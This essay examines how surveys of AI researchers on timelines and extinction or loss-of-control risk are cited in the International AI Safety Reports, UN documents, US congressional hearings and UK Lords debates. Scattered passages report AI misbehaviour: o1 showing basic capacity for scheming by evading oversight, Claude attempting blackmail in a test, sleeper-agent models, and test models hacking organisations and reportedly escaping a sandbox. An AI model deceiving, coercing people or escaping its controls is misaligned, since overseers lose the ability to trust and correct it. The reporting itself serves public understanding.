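The interim report's section on loss of control explains why an old worry has become more prominent. One reason, the writers say, is that "a subset of researchers now believe" sufficiently advanced AI agents could arrive sooner than previously thought. (Agents are systems that plan and act with little supervision.) The writers give three references for this:

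- *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a 2023 paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, with Mindermann as its last author
- a written statement that Bengio gave to a US Senate forum in 2023
- the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues

Of the three references, the survey is the best evidence of what researchers in general believe, since the other two mainly show what Bengio and his co-authors think. The survey's averaged forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey.

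The survey supports the report's claim that expected timelines have shortened, but the report leaves out nearly everything a policymaker would need to judge the change.

| Point checked | In the interim report | In the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who was asked | "A subset of researchers" | 2,778 authors from six publication venues |
| What was asked | When "sufficiently advanced" AI agents could arrive | When machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
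| Statistic | None | Averaged forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 |
| Number of answers | None | 2,778 for the whole survey |
| Caveats | None | A similar question about occupations gave 2116 |

"A subset" also understates the finding, because the earlier date is an average across everyone who answered that question. But the two surveys had different respondents, and the later one covered more conferences, so the 13-year shift does not measure how far individuals changed their minds.

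The survey's dates would have been more useful in the interim report's chapter on capabilities, which discusses whether AI will reach a broadly human level, but that chapter does not use the survey. The report numbers its references in order of first appearance, and Grace and colleagues are number 488, in the section on loss of control. The capabilities chapter cites *Managing AI Risks* again for the view that larger models could reach human level, and sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell for the opposing view. Mitchell wrote the essay that fact-checked the slogan about half of AI researchers. The chapter gives no date for human-level AI, although British officials had taken such dates from earlier surveys seven months before.

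The same chapter describes recent progress as "often surpassing the expectations of AI experts on some metrics" but cites no source. Only a record of earlier forecasts could support that claim. The UK discussion paper had at least cited an exercise that scored the 2016 survey's predictions.

The writers were willing to cite survey percentages. The section on jobs cites a survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in seven countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which around 80% of workers who used AI said it had improved their performance. The report gives the number of participants, their industries and their answers, but it gives none of these details for the surveys of AI researchers.

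### Loss of control without a number

The interim report divides experts into three groups: those who think loss of control is implausible, those who think it is likely, and those who think it is unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. It cites no source for this division and does not give the size of each group.

The international reports could draw on better data than British officials had in October 2023. Grace and colleagues released their survey results in January 2024, four months before the interim report. About four times as many researchers answered the question about extinction through loss of control as in 2022, and the median answer was again 10%.

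The report comes close to explaining why it leaves out such figures. It notes that researchers have no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control, and that expert opinion can offer some guidance where research is scarce, but "the opinions of scientists cannot replace this research". That is a good reason not to present 10% as a measurement of the danger, but a much weaker reason to omit the survey from a passage about what experts think, because surveys are how expert opinion is studied. Without a survey figure, readers can't tell whether "some" means 3% of researchers or 40%.

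Who counts as an expert also matters a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience poll at Harvard that adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction from future AI advances. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the original question. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap.

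The researchers' mean was 16.2%, more than three times their median, because a minority gave very high answers. It would be accurate to say that some of these experts think catastrophe is likely, but readers would need the figures to know that they are a minority.

The report does not mention another problem with quoting the survey here. It treats loss of control as not necessarily catastrophic, and compares it to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The survey asked only about cases that end in extinction or severe disempowerment. Anyone who gives those cases a 10% chance should give loss of control in general at least 10%. Quoting 10% as the probability of losing control would therefore probably understate what the median respondent believed.

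The time frame creates the opposite problem. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report discusses loss of control "within the next several years" in its executive summary, whereas the survey's question on control had no deadline. A respondent could put the chance at 10% over the long run and close to zero before 2030.

### What changed in January 2025

The writers kept most of the interim report's account of expert opinion for the first full edition, but altered some of the wording.

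| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who expects advanced AI sooner | "A subset of researchers" | "Some researchers" |
| What they expect | "Sufficiently advanced general-purpose AI agents" | "Highly capable AI systems" |
| Middle view of loss of control | A "low-likelihood" risk | A "modest-likelihood" risk |
| The 2023 statement on extinction | Does not explicitly refer to loss of control | Loss of control was among the concerns behind it |
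| Percentage for loss of control | None | None |

The sentence about timing again has three references, probably the same three. The phrase "highly capable AI systems" is closer to what the survey asked about, because the definition of human-level machine intelligence does not require machines to act as agents.

The change from "low" to "modest" is harder to account for. Neither edition gives a source for its word, and the later one does not explain the revision. AI Impacts published no new survey results between the two editions, so new results from its surveys were not the reason. Either word could reasonably describe a median of 5% or 10%, but a minister who compared the two editions might conclude that expert concern had grown.

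The writers also became less careful with the extinction statement. In 2024, they pointed out that it does not mention loss of control. In 2025, they wrote that loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign it. This is very likely true of many signatories, but the statement gives no reasons.

The section on loss of control no longer includes the remark that opinion cannot replace research. Instead, it attributes the disagreement partly to the difficulty of extrapolating from the available evidence. It then breaks the likelihood into two questions: whether future AI systems will be able to undermine human control, and whether they would do so.

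For the first question, the writers rely largely on tests of existing models. Before releasing its o1 models, OpenAI ran or commissioned evaluations of ten relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion and self-replication, which found rudimentary versions of several. One outside organisation found that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, meaning the pursuit of goals by evading human oversight. In listing the main gaps in the evidence, the writers ask for more studies of current models, analysis of specific threats and more realistic mathematical models, but not for better surveys or forecasts.

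Bengio's note at the front of the report gives some support to this preference. Between the report's completion on 5 December 2024 and its publication, OpenAI announced that a newer model, o3, had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that, Bengio writes, "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". If leading researchers can be so wrong about the near future, their forecasts for the 2040s deserve some scepticism. However, these experts expected too little progress, so their error does not suggest that the surveys exaggerate how soon capable AI will arrive.

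Bengio put similar weight on tests when the 2026 edition came out. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he says that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year" and that empirical evidence for them is now appearing. The article mentions early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's ability to recognise, for example, whether it is being tested). According to its executive summary, the 2026 edition aims to set out what is known about the risks "as concretely as possible".

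They present this as help with an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Tests help by establishing what a model can do today. Estimating the probability that people will lose control of a later model still takes human judgement, so test results cannot fully replace a survey.

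### How the climate panel expresses confidence

Bengio (2024), in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, says that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the international AI safety reports. The IPCC is the UN body that assesses climate research, and its authors report expert judgement more formally, using a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty.

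They first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they assign one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they choose a term with a set range:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
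| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These ratings come from teams of authors who have assessed the literature together. They are not the results of a poll.

Under this system, the interim report's discussion of loss of control would probably have been rated low confidence, based on limited evidence and low agreement. Policymakers could see from that rating that the research is thin as well as that the experts are divided, while the phrase "experts disagree" conveys only the division. A fixed scale would also have made it harder to replace "low-likelihood" with "modest-likelihood" without comment, because each term would need its own range.

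The ranges matter because similar words can stand for different probabilities. A 5% chance of extinction would be "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, while "highly unlikely" meant 10–20% in the UK government's annex on future risks.

The IPCC's method would not suit every AI risk. Climate scientists have long observational records and physical models, but nobody has yet observed the loss of control that the reports describe, so an official-sounding probability term could make a guess look like a finding. In his closing note to the interim report, Bengio wrote that he expected the next edition to be "more explicit about how compelling particular pieces of research are" in some cases. This would be a smaller step, since it would mean grading individual studies, while the IPCC also grades the conclusions drawn from them.

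### The United Nations' own poll

The UN polled experts itself. Its High-level Advisory Body on AI, formed in October 2023, commissioned an "AI Risk Global Pulse Check" for its 2024 report. The UN printed the responses in an annex.

The poll was one part of a larger consultation. *Governing AI for Humanity*, eTrade for all's web page summarising the report, lists more than 2,000 participants, 18 in-depth discussions with experts, over 50 consultation sessions and more than 250 written submissions. The figure of 2,000 covers the whole consultation, so it is not the poll's sample size.

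A body that runs its own poll can write the questions to fit its report, which avoids the mismatches of definition and time frame that arise with the AI Impacts surveys. Printing the responses also lets readers check the report's claims against them. GO-Science did not print responses when it consulted more than 50 experts for the UK annex. The drawback is that the poll is less independent of the report, because the advisory body commissioned the poll, interpreted the answers and then made seven recommendations. By contrast, AI Impacts designed its surveys without any government report in mind, and Bengio's writers make no recommendations.

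*Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN's AI Advisory Body, says that it represents "a majority consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which findings were in dispute. Seoighe's two printed objections to Bengio's interim report are more informative because they show who disagreed and about what.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, discusses the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The same phrase appears in the January 2025 safety report from Bengio's series. The ITU adds that researchers lack consensus about how such risks arise and how to manage them. The surveys measured a different disagreement, about how probable extinction is. Two researchers could both put the risk at 5% and still disagree about its causes and remedies.

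The UN has since set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from every region. The UN (2026) announced the panel's preliminary report in a press release on 1 July 2026, with a warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

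## What has the US Congress been told about the surveys?

The 2024 international safety report claims that some researchers now expect advanced AI sooner, and one of its three references for this is a statement Yoshua Bengio gave to a US Senate forum in December 2023. The statement contains no survey, and Bengio supports his view of when human-level AI might arrive with the opinions of three people, including himself.

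Other speakers in Congress have described expert opinion in much the same way. On 25 July 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned Bengio and two other witnesses about AI. Neither the transcript nor the three written testimonies contain a figure from a survey of AI researchers. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the December forum that building smarter-than-human AI too early would probably lead to human extinction, but he cited no survey. In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders warned the Senate about loss of control over AI, also without citing a survey.

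These records are a small part of what Congress has heard about AI, so other witnesses may have quoted the surveys. The speakers in these records told legislators what experts believe about human-level AI and extinction, which the surveys measure, but they relied on eminent individuals, private conversations and a signed statement instead of the surveys.

### How a figure enters the record

A witness can include a survey figure in a written statement, say it aloud or send it later in answer to written questions. Members of Congress can quote it themselves or ask to add an article containing it to the record, and government researchers can include it in a report. Any of these routes gives the figure some official standing, even if nobody has checked it against the original source.

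The July 2023 hearing shows how loosely testimony can be checked. The witnesses took an oath, according to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), but an oath does little to catch honest mistakes or generous rounding. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, the University of California, Berkeley computer scientist quoted an investor's figure that eight organisations had raised $20 billion in three months to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). That is less than $7 billion a month. When he spoke, he said "roughly $10 billion a month". He may have seen newer numbers, but no senator asked about the difference.

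Articles can enter the record with even less scrutiny. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked to add a Wall Street Journal article about Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, answered "Without objection", and it was added. Hawley also read out the article's figures for the contractors' average pay, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. A senator could just as easily have added an article containing the slogan about half of AI researchers.

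Questioning works better as a check. Hawley asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whether Google had invested $300 million in the AI company for a stake of at least 10%, as the press had reported. Amodei said that sounded "broadly correct". Senators could ask a witness about a survey figure in the same way, but only a witness who had read the survey could correct it.

Witnesses can also correct or add to their testimony after a hearing. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks for written questions and further thoughts. The record of another hearing that September, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), includes Microsoft president Brad Smith's answers to written questions.

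The record of a House hearing may be in several places. For one AI hearing in September 2025, the House printed the witnesses' spoken statements but directed readers to an online repository for their written statements and for documents that members had submitted. Someone who searched only the printed transcript would miss any figure that a witness wrote but didn't say aloud.

Sanders (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*, is a February speech from the Senate floor, where senators face no witnesses and often no questions. Sanders cited a prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. He restated this as 100 times the impact. The multiplication was his own, but it appears in the Congressional Record directly after Hassabis's name.

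### The hearing of July 2023

In his opening remarks, Blumenthal praised the witnesses for their "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers and said that many other experts had mentioned an existential threat. AI Impacts had published its 2022 survey the year before, so there was already a figure for how many.

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) concentrates on the danger that AI would help far more people carry out large biological attacks within two to three years. Its evidence is a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts, which Amodei extrapolated to future models. He described the results only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. The public could check the 2022 survey but not this study. Still, a poll of machine learning authors would have given the subcommittee very little information about biological weapons.

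Amodei spoke only briefly about extinction. He called the long-term risks "at least potentially real" and said he had signed the 2023 extinction statement, which he paraphrased as saying that humanity "should not neglect" these risks. The original statement, which Russell quoted in full, is stronger, since it calls for reducing the risk of extinction to be "a global priority".

Russell also came closest to presenting a survey. He wrote that "every single AI researcher I have spoken to in the last year" had told him that AGI felt much closer than previously estimated. This amounts to an informal poll of his own contacts, and he does not say how many there were. His testimony has 44 footnotes, including one for the next researcher he quotes, but this claim rests on private conversations that a footnote could not document.

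The surveys published by that July showed much less movement. The AI Impacts date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence had moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts began collecting answers for its third survey three months after the hearing, and the date in that survey was 2047. Russell had probably noticed a real change of mind in his conversations, one that the 2022 survey missed because it closed before ChatGPT's release. However, "every single" researcher is a much stronger claim than the later survey supports.

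Russell then quoted people who expected AGI soon. Geoffrey Hinton had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more, and now said 5 to 20. Hassabis would "not be surprised" by something like AGI within a decade. An unnamed leading researcher thought it was possible "from now onwards". Russell was more cautious. He doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to reach AGI, listed three kinds of breakthrough that were still missing, and said it was very hard to predict when they would come.

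In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio wrote that many top researchers had revised their estimates, "including us three", meaning himself, Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. They now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades, but the views of three prizewinners can't show what the rest of the field thinks. He defined human-level AI as AI that is comparable to or better than humans on most cognitive tasks. The AI Impacts definition requires machines to do every task, so Bengio's date should be earlier even if everyone agreed about the pace of progress.

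Near the end of his testimony, Bengio used an argument from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that nobody would let a plane take off if there were "this much expert disagreement" about whether it would land safely. The argument depends on how much disagreement there is, and Bengio did not say. The 2022 survey would have supported Piper's point fairly well, since nearly half of its respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance and a quarter gave it none. Senators would also have learned that a sizeable minority of researchers saw no danger of this kind.

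Bengio offered one number about catastrophe when he spoke. He calculated that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI appearing "by maybe a factor of 100". He gave no starting probability, so senators could not tell how much the risk would fall. A hundredfold reduction would be an enormous benefit if the probability started at 10%, but would hardly matter if it started at one in a million. The 10% median for extinction through loss of control could have served as a very rough starting point, although a rogue AI might appear without causing extinction.

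### How Blumenthal summarised the witnesses

In the second round of questions, Blumenthal told the witnesses, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away" from superhuman AI. He added that it was perhaps a couple of years off, but their own testimony was more varied.

| Speaker or survey | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal's summary | Superhuman AI | "perhaps just a couple of years" |
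| Amodei | AI that could enable large biological attacks | Two to three years |
| Amodei | Truly autonomous models | Later than that, but perhaps not by much |
| Bengio | AI at or above human level on most cognitive tasks | A few years to a couple of decades |
| Russell | AGI | After several breakthroughs, with timing "very difficult" to predict |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2059 |

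Bengio politely corrected the chair, saying there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that it could take a few years or a couple of decades. Amodei expected autonomous models somewhat later than the biological risks, and Russell did not return to the timing. The transcript therefore includes a partial correction, but anyone who quoted only the chair's overstatement would report a consensus that did not exist.

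Blumenthal had done something similar at the start, when he said that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away. Of the written testimonies, only Amodei's contains such a forecast, and it says two to three years. These changes are small, and Blumenthal had evidently read the testimony carefully. Survey figures would be at least as easy to distort, because they come with conditions and definitions that are tedious to repeat aloud.

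The survey date in the table is far later than any the senators heard, partly because the survey used a demanding definition and was conducted before ChatGPT's release. The choice of witnesses also matters, because all three had signed the extinction statement. A quarter of respondents to the 2022 survey put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at zero. If the subcommittee had instead picked three of the respondents at random, the senators would have had about a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of hearing from at least one person who gave that answer.

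Committees have good reasons to prefer Bengio to a random conference-paper author. But a panel may agree simply because of whom the committee invited. A survey can put the panel's views in context, even when its respondents know less than the witnesses.

### The Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios"

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held AI Insight Forums in 2023. The one on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" met on 6 December, and the participants' written statements are on his Senate website.

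In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio again cited the three Turing Award winners, writing that they expected AGI in "a few years to a few decades". In July, he had given the upper limit as "a couple of decades". He did not explain the change, which may only reflect a different definition. The December statement defines AGI as systems that match or surpass people in "most or all knowledge work". International experts later cited this statement as evidence of shorter timelines, although the upper end of its range was, if anything, later than in July.

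Bengio also wrote that "all academic work I am aware of" on the subject pointed to catastrophe as a distinct rather than remote possibility. The surveys would have given him some support, since few people would call a 5% or 10% chance of extinction remote, but citing them would also have required him to mention the researchers who gave it no chance. He acknowledged uncertainty about the timing and plausibility of his scenarios and referred readers to a collection of counterarguments on his blog.

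He probably knew about the surveys when he left them out. Sören Mindermann, who had helped with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, gave him feedback on both the July testimony and the December statement.

Bourgon went much further than Bengio. His organisation, MIRI, is a Berkeley nonprofit that has studied the safety of smarter-than-human AI since 2000. In his *Written statement* (2023), Bourgon argues that nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems reliably want what people want. If developers build them before solving that problem, he writes, "the most likely outcome" is human extinction.

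Bourgon's only claim about the wider field is that "a growing number of AI researchers" think it increasingly likely that human-level AI will arrive within ten years. He gives no source for this, although he links to a Wikipedia article on the extinction of other species and a RAND working paper on the security of AI systems. Showing that the number is growing would take at least two surveys. AI Impacts had results from two by then, but their 50% dates were only two years apart. Much better evidence appeared in January 2024, about a month after the forum, when the third survey's results came out.

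Bourgon accurately presents his view of extinction as "MIRI's assessment" and does not say that other researchers share it. The surveys would have made clear how unusual it was. The median respondent in 2022 gave extinction or severe disempowerment a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question. This does not quite contradict Bourgon, because his prediction assumes that developers fail to solve the technical problem first, and the survey questions leave that open. A researcher who expects someone to find a solution in time could agree with his prediction and still answer 10%. But few senators would have noticed the distinction, and quoting the survey could easily have made his warning sound extreme.

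The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later book by MIRI authors, presents the survey to a different audience. Its page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* opens with the 2022 results, reporting that 48% of 738 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The percentage is right, and the page keeps the survey's own example of such an outcome, human extinction. It calls the respondents "attendees" of two conferences, but AI Impacts contacted people who had published papers there. It also omits the 17% response rate and the question's assumption that human-level machine intelligence will exist. Even so, this is a better citation than the slogan about half of AI researchers, because it includes "at least" and the number of respondents.

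On the book's website, the figure correctly shows that worry about catastrophe is widespread. It would have given less support to Bourgon's argument in the Senate that catastrophe was the most likely outcome, because only a minority of researchers would have agreed.

He also asked governments to prevent smarter-than-human AI until there is "a broad scientific consensus" that it is safe. Governments would then need a way to tell when scientists had reached a consensus, and a well-designed survey would be an obvious candidate.

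### A different kind of survey

Hodan Omaar, a technology policy analyst, was more sceptical at the same forum. She advised policymakers to "sift through the noise" about AGI while still contending with its potential risks. She thought one of the most necessary tasks was to better understand how existential threats might arise.

In support, she cites a "2020 survey on existential risk scenarios", which appears to be a literature review rather than a poll of researchers. Academics use "survey" for both, so anyone searching congressional documents for the word could easily count her statement as a citation of expert opinion. A literature review can describe how a catastrophe might happen and what is wrong with the arguments for it, but not how many researchers find those arguments convincing.

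### Critics, film clips and Nobel laureates

The Senate subcommittee that heard Bengio in July 2023 held another hearing on 17 September 2024, with witnesses who had worked at AI companies. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) lists among them Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, who had criticised AI Impacts' choice of conferences. Senators could have asked her, as a well-informed critic, how far to trust the surveys.

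Speakers at a House hearing on 25 June 2025 took extinction more seriously than its title suggests. Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* gives the title as "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about research in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario. He also raised a paper on "sleeper agents", AI systems that could behave normally for months before turning harmful.

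Film clips and experiments have an advantage over surveys in a hearing because they give people something to picture. They differ greatly as evidence, since the blackmail test shows what one model did under particular conditions and *The Matrix* shows only what its makers imagined. Krishnamoorthi also played a news clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. The official transcript records the clip only as "Video shown", followed by his description of it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

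Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, said in written testimony that "Nobel laureates in physics and computer science speak in unison" about the existential risk from superintelligence (Beall, 2025). There is no Nobel Prize in computer science, but the more serious problem is the word "unison", which implies that experts agree. Researchers' answers in the AI Impacts surveys ranged from no chance of an extremely bad outcome to very high probabilities. Beall may have meant only a few famous scientists, such as Hinton, who won the physics prize in 2024.

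Beall also attended a House roundtable on 16 April 2026, where Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked almost the same question AI Impacts had asked researchers. He wanted to know whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news account on the Office of Rep. Dave Min's website, does not report anyone answering with a percentage. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us", then urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously.

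Atkinson's answer is compatible with most of the survey results. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% doesn't think AI is going to kill everyone, but can still want the government to pay for safety research. Crane asked a yes-or-no question, so someone who saw a 5% risk could give the same answer as someone who saw none.

### Sanders and the estimate of 10–20%

Sanders has probably done more than any other senator to bring the risk of extinction from AI into debate. In his February 2026 speech, he cited a poll in which 72% of American teenagers said they had used AI for companionship, and a Stanford finding that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in relative terms. He also cited an estimate from a report he had released himself that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years.

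He gave no figure for the likelihood of loss of control, but said "many experts", including Hinton, had told him there was "a real chance" of it. That phrase could mean 2% or 50%, and listeners will probably choose whichever seems right to them. The UK government's discussion paper also gives no figure for loss of control.

Elsewhere, Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades, according to an article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The article covers a briefing that Sanders held with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

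This estimate also came up at a congressional event, according to Citizen Portal's *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk*, an apparently automated summary. In it, the chair attributes an estimate of 10–20% to "some researchers" and asks if it is exaggerated. The witness replies that the risk of ending civilisation is probably "a lot higher than 20%", basing this on a paper his team had presented at NeurIPS.

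The summary doesn't give the witness's name or the date. The exchange closely resembles one at a discussion Sanders held on Capitol Hill in spring 2026. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* lists Xue Lan and Zeng Yi from China among the participants. In a separate Citizen Portal summary of a Sanders discussion with American and Chinese panellists, Tegmark says that the danger may exceed the commonly cited figures, so he may well be the unnamed witness.

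If the summary is accurate, Hinton's estimate alone had been presented as a figure from "some researchers". The chair then used it as the starting point, and the only question was whether it was too high. A survey figure would have been a lower starting point. In 2023, the median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years was 5%, and 41% of the researchers asked said 10% or more. Hinton gives at least 10% to extinction alone within 30 years, so he is more worried than most of them. He may have better reasons than they do, but legislators should know that his estimate is not typical.

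### After extinction became front-page news

Public attention to the risk rose sharply in September 2026. The estimates in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) again come from prominent individuals. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The article also gives estimates from Hinton and Elon Musk.

| Source | Estimate | Event | Time limit |
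|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Hinton, in Common Dreams | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades |
| Hinton, in Axios | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Musk, in Axios | As high as 20% | Human extinction | None given |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (655 researchers) | Median of 5% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (1,321 researchers) | Median of 5% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None |

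The survey medians are lower than every individual estimate in the table, even though they cover a wider range of outcomes. Journalists prefer to quote people with striking views, and a researcher who thinks the risk is 1% has less reason to announce it, so legislators who follow the news will tend to hear figures from the more worried researchers. The two rows for Hinton also show how easily a time limit gets left out. A 10–20% chance within 30 years is considerably more alarming than the same chance over all future time.

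Members of Congress have also made arguments that do not depend on forecasts. On 10 August 2026, a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. It begins with recent incidents in which test models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organisations. One OpenAI model reportedly escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Such incidents are much harder to dismiss as speculation than a survey's median estimate, though they do not show how likely extinction is.

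On 3 September, Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his call to pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Common Dreams' coverage (2026) of his legislative campaign with Representative Greg Casar includes polling of voters, not AI researchers. Knowing what voters will support is more useful to a politician trying to pass a bill than knowing what conference authors predict.

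The same article quotes William Lawrence, then a Democratic nominee for the House in Michigan, who asked people to consider "even a 5% chance of a bioweapon being set loose", among other disasters. His 5% happens to match the best-known median in the AI Impacts surveys, but he offered it as a hypothetical, did not credit it to any researcher, and applied it to events the surveys had not asked about.

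## How have the surveys been quoted in the UK Parliament and other parliaments?

At least two members of the House of Lords have quoted the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Lord St John of Bletso cited it in July 2023 but distanced himself from what he called an "alarmist approach". In January 2026, Lord Strasburger used it to argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. Neither peer said who had run the survey or how many people had answered. In two other debates on AI safety, in December 2025 and earlier in January 2026, members supported their warnings with estimates from famous individuals, as speakers in the US Congress mostly did.

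### The January 2026 debate on a moratorium

On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. During the exchange, Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, quoted the survey, saying that a majority of AI researchers in 2022 had "assigned at least a 10% chance" to the risk of superintelligence causing "an outcome as bad as human extinction". The transcript is on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes Hansard, the official report of debates.

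He did not say where he had found the figure. Hunt and another speaker, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, but Strasburger did not mention any group.

Lovkush's blog post *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, which collects quotations from the debate, reproduces Strasburger's sentence accurately. It leaves out Lord Markham, the Conservative who spoke last before the minister. Markham gave a risk figure of about the same size but opposed a one-sided moratorium, and his was the main speech in which a peer drew a different conclusion from such a number.

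The citation check gives similar results for Strasburger and St John, although they worded the survey's finding differently.

| Point checked | St John, July 2023 | Strasburger, January 2026 | The 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was asked | "Leading AI researchers" | "AI researchers" | Authors from two machine learning conferences |
| What was asked | Extinction through human inability to control AI | Superintelligence causing an outcome "as bad as human extinction" | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment through human inability to control future advanced AI |
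| Statistic | 50% gave 10% or more | A majority gave at least 10% | Median of 10% |
| Number of answers | None | None | 162 |
| Caveats | None | None | 17% response rate for the whole survey; median of 5% on the broader question |

Strasburger's wording is better than the slogan about AI killing everyone. He kept "at least", and "as bad as human extinction" can include the severe disempowerment that the question also covered. Peers had been advised to speak for no more than four minutes, but a fuller version would have added only a few seconds. He could have said that at least half of the 162 machine learning researchers who answered saw a 10% or greater chance of humans losing control of AI, causing extinction or something as bad.

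### Where the majority came from

The 2022 survey asked three questions about catastrophe, and only the one about loss of control had a majority of answers at 10% or above. The median of its 162 answers is midway between the 81st and the 82nd. Both were very likely 10%, because people answer in round numbers, and in that case at least 82 people said 10% or more. Strasburger was therefore almost certainly right to say "a majority", though the split may have been only 82 to 80.

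However, he was answering his own, much broader question about the risk that "one or more of these doomsday scenarios" would happen, and he did not mention loss of control in that sentence. His scenarios included a small group using superintelligence to concentrate power, states using it for totalitarian surveillance, and terrorists using it to design lethal pathogens. People could do all of these while keeping full control of the AI. The survey's question about AI advances in general fits his list better, and its median was half as high.

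He also replaced the survey's "future advanced AI systems" with superintelligence. A respondent who answered 10% may have been thinking of a less capable system.

The results of the larger 2023 survey had been out for two years by then. Its majority on loss of control was only 51%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, so Strasburger could not have cited a clear majority from that survey either.

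Strasburger then said that "reviews of expert reviews" suggest a 5% to 20% probability of existential catastrophe. He may have meant reviews of expert views, but he did not name any, so listeners could not check the range. It is wide enough to include the medians from all the AI Impacts extinction questions.

Markham said that some "very serious and knowledgeable people" talk about "risks of 10% or so", without saying who they were, what they thought might happen or by when. He agreed that 10% was significant, but he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda developing superintelligence first, and argued that a one-sided moratorium would constrain the West.

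### A podcast in July 2023

The Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July 2023, the day before Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to the US Senate. St John, a crossbencher, said he had listened to the podcast "The AI Dilemma" the previous day (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He was alarmed that half of leading AI researchers saw "a 10% or greater chance" of humans going extinct through their inability to control AI.

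St John gave the familiar slogan in one of its more accurate forms. He included both "or greater" and the reference to control, so anyone who knew the survey could have identified the exact question. The word "leading" is harder to defend, because AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading conferences and did not select them for eminence.

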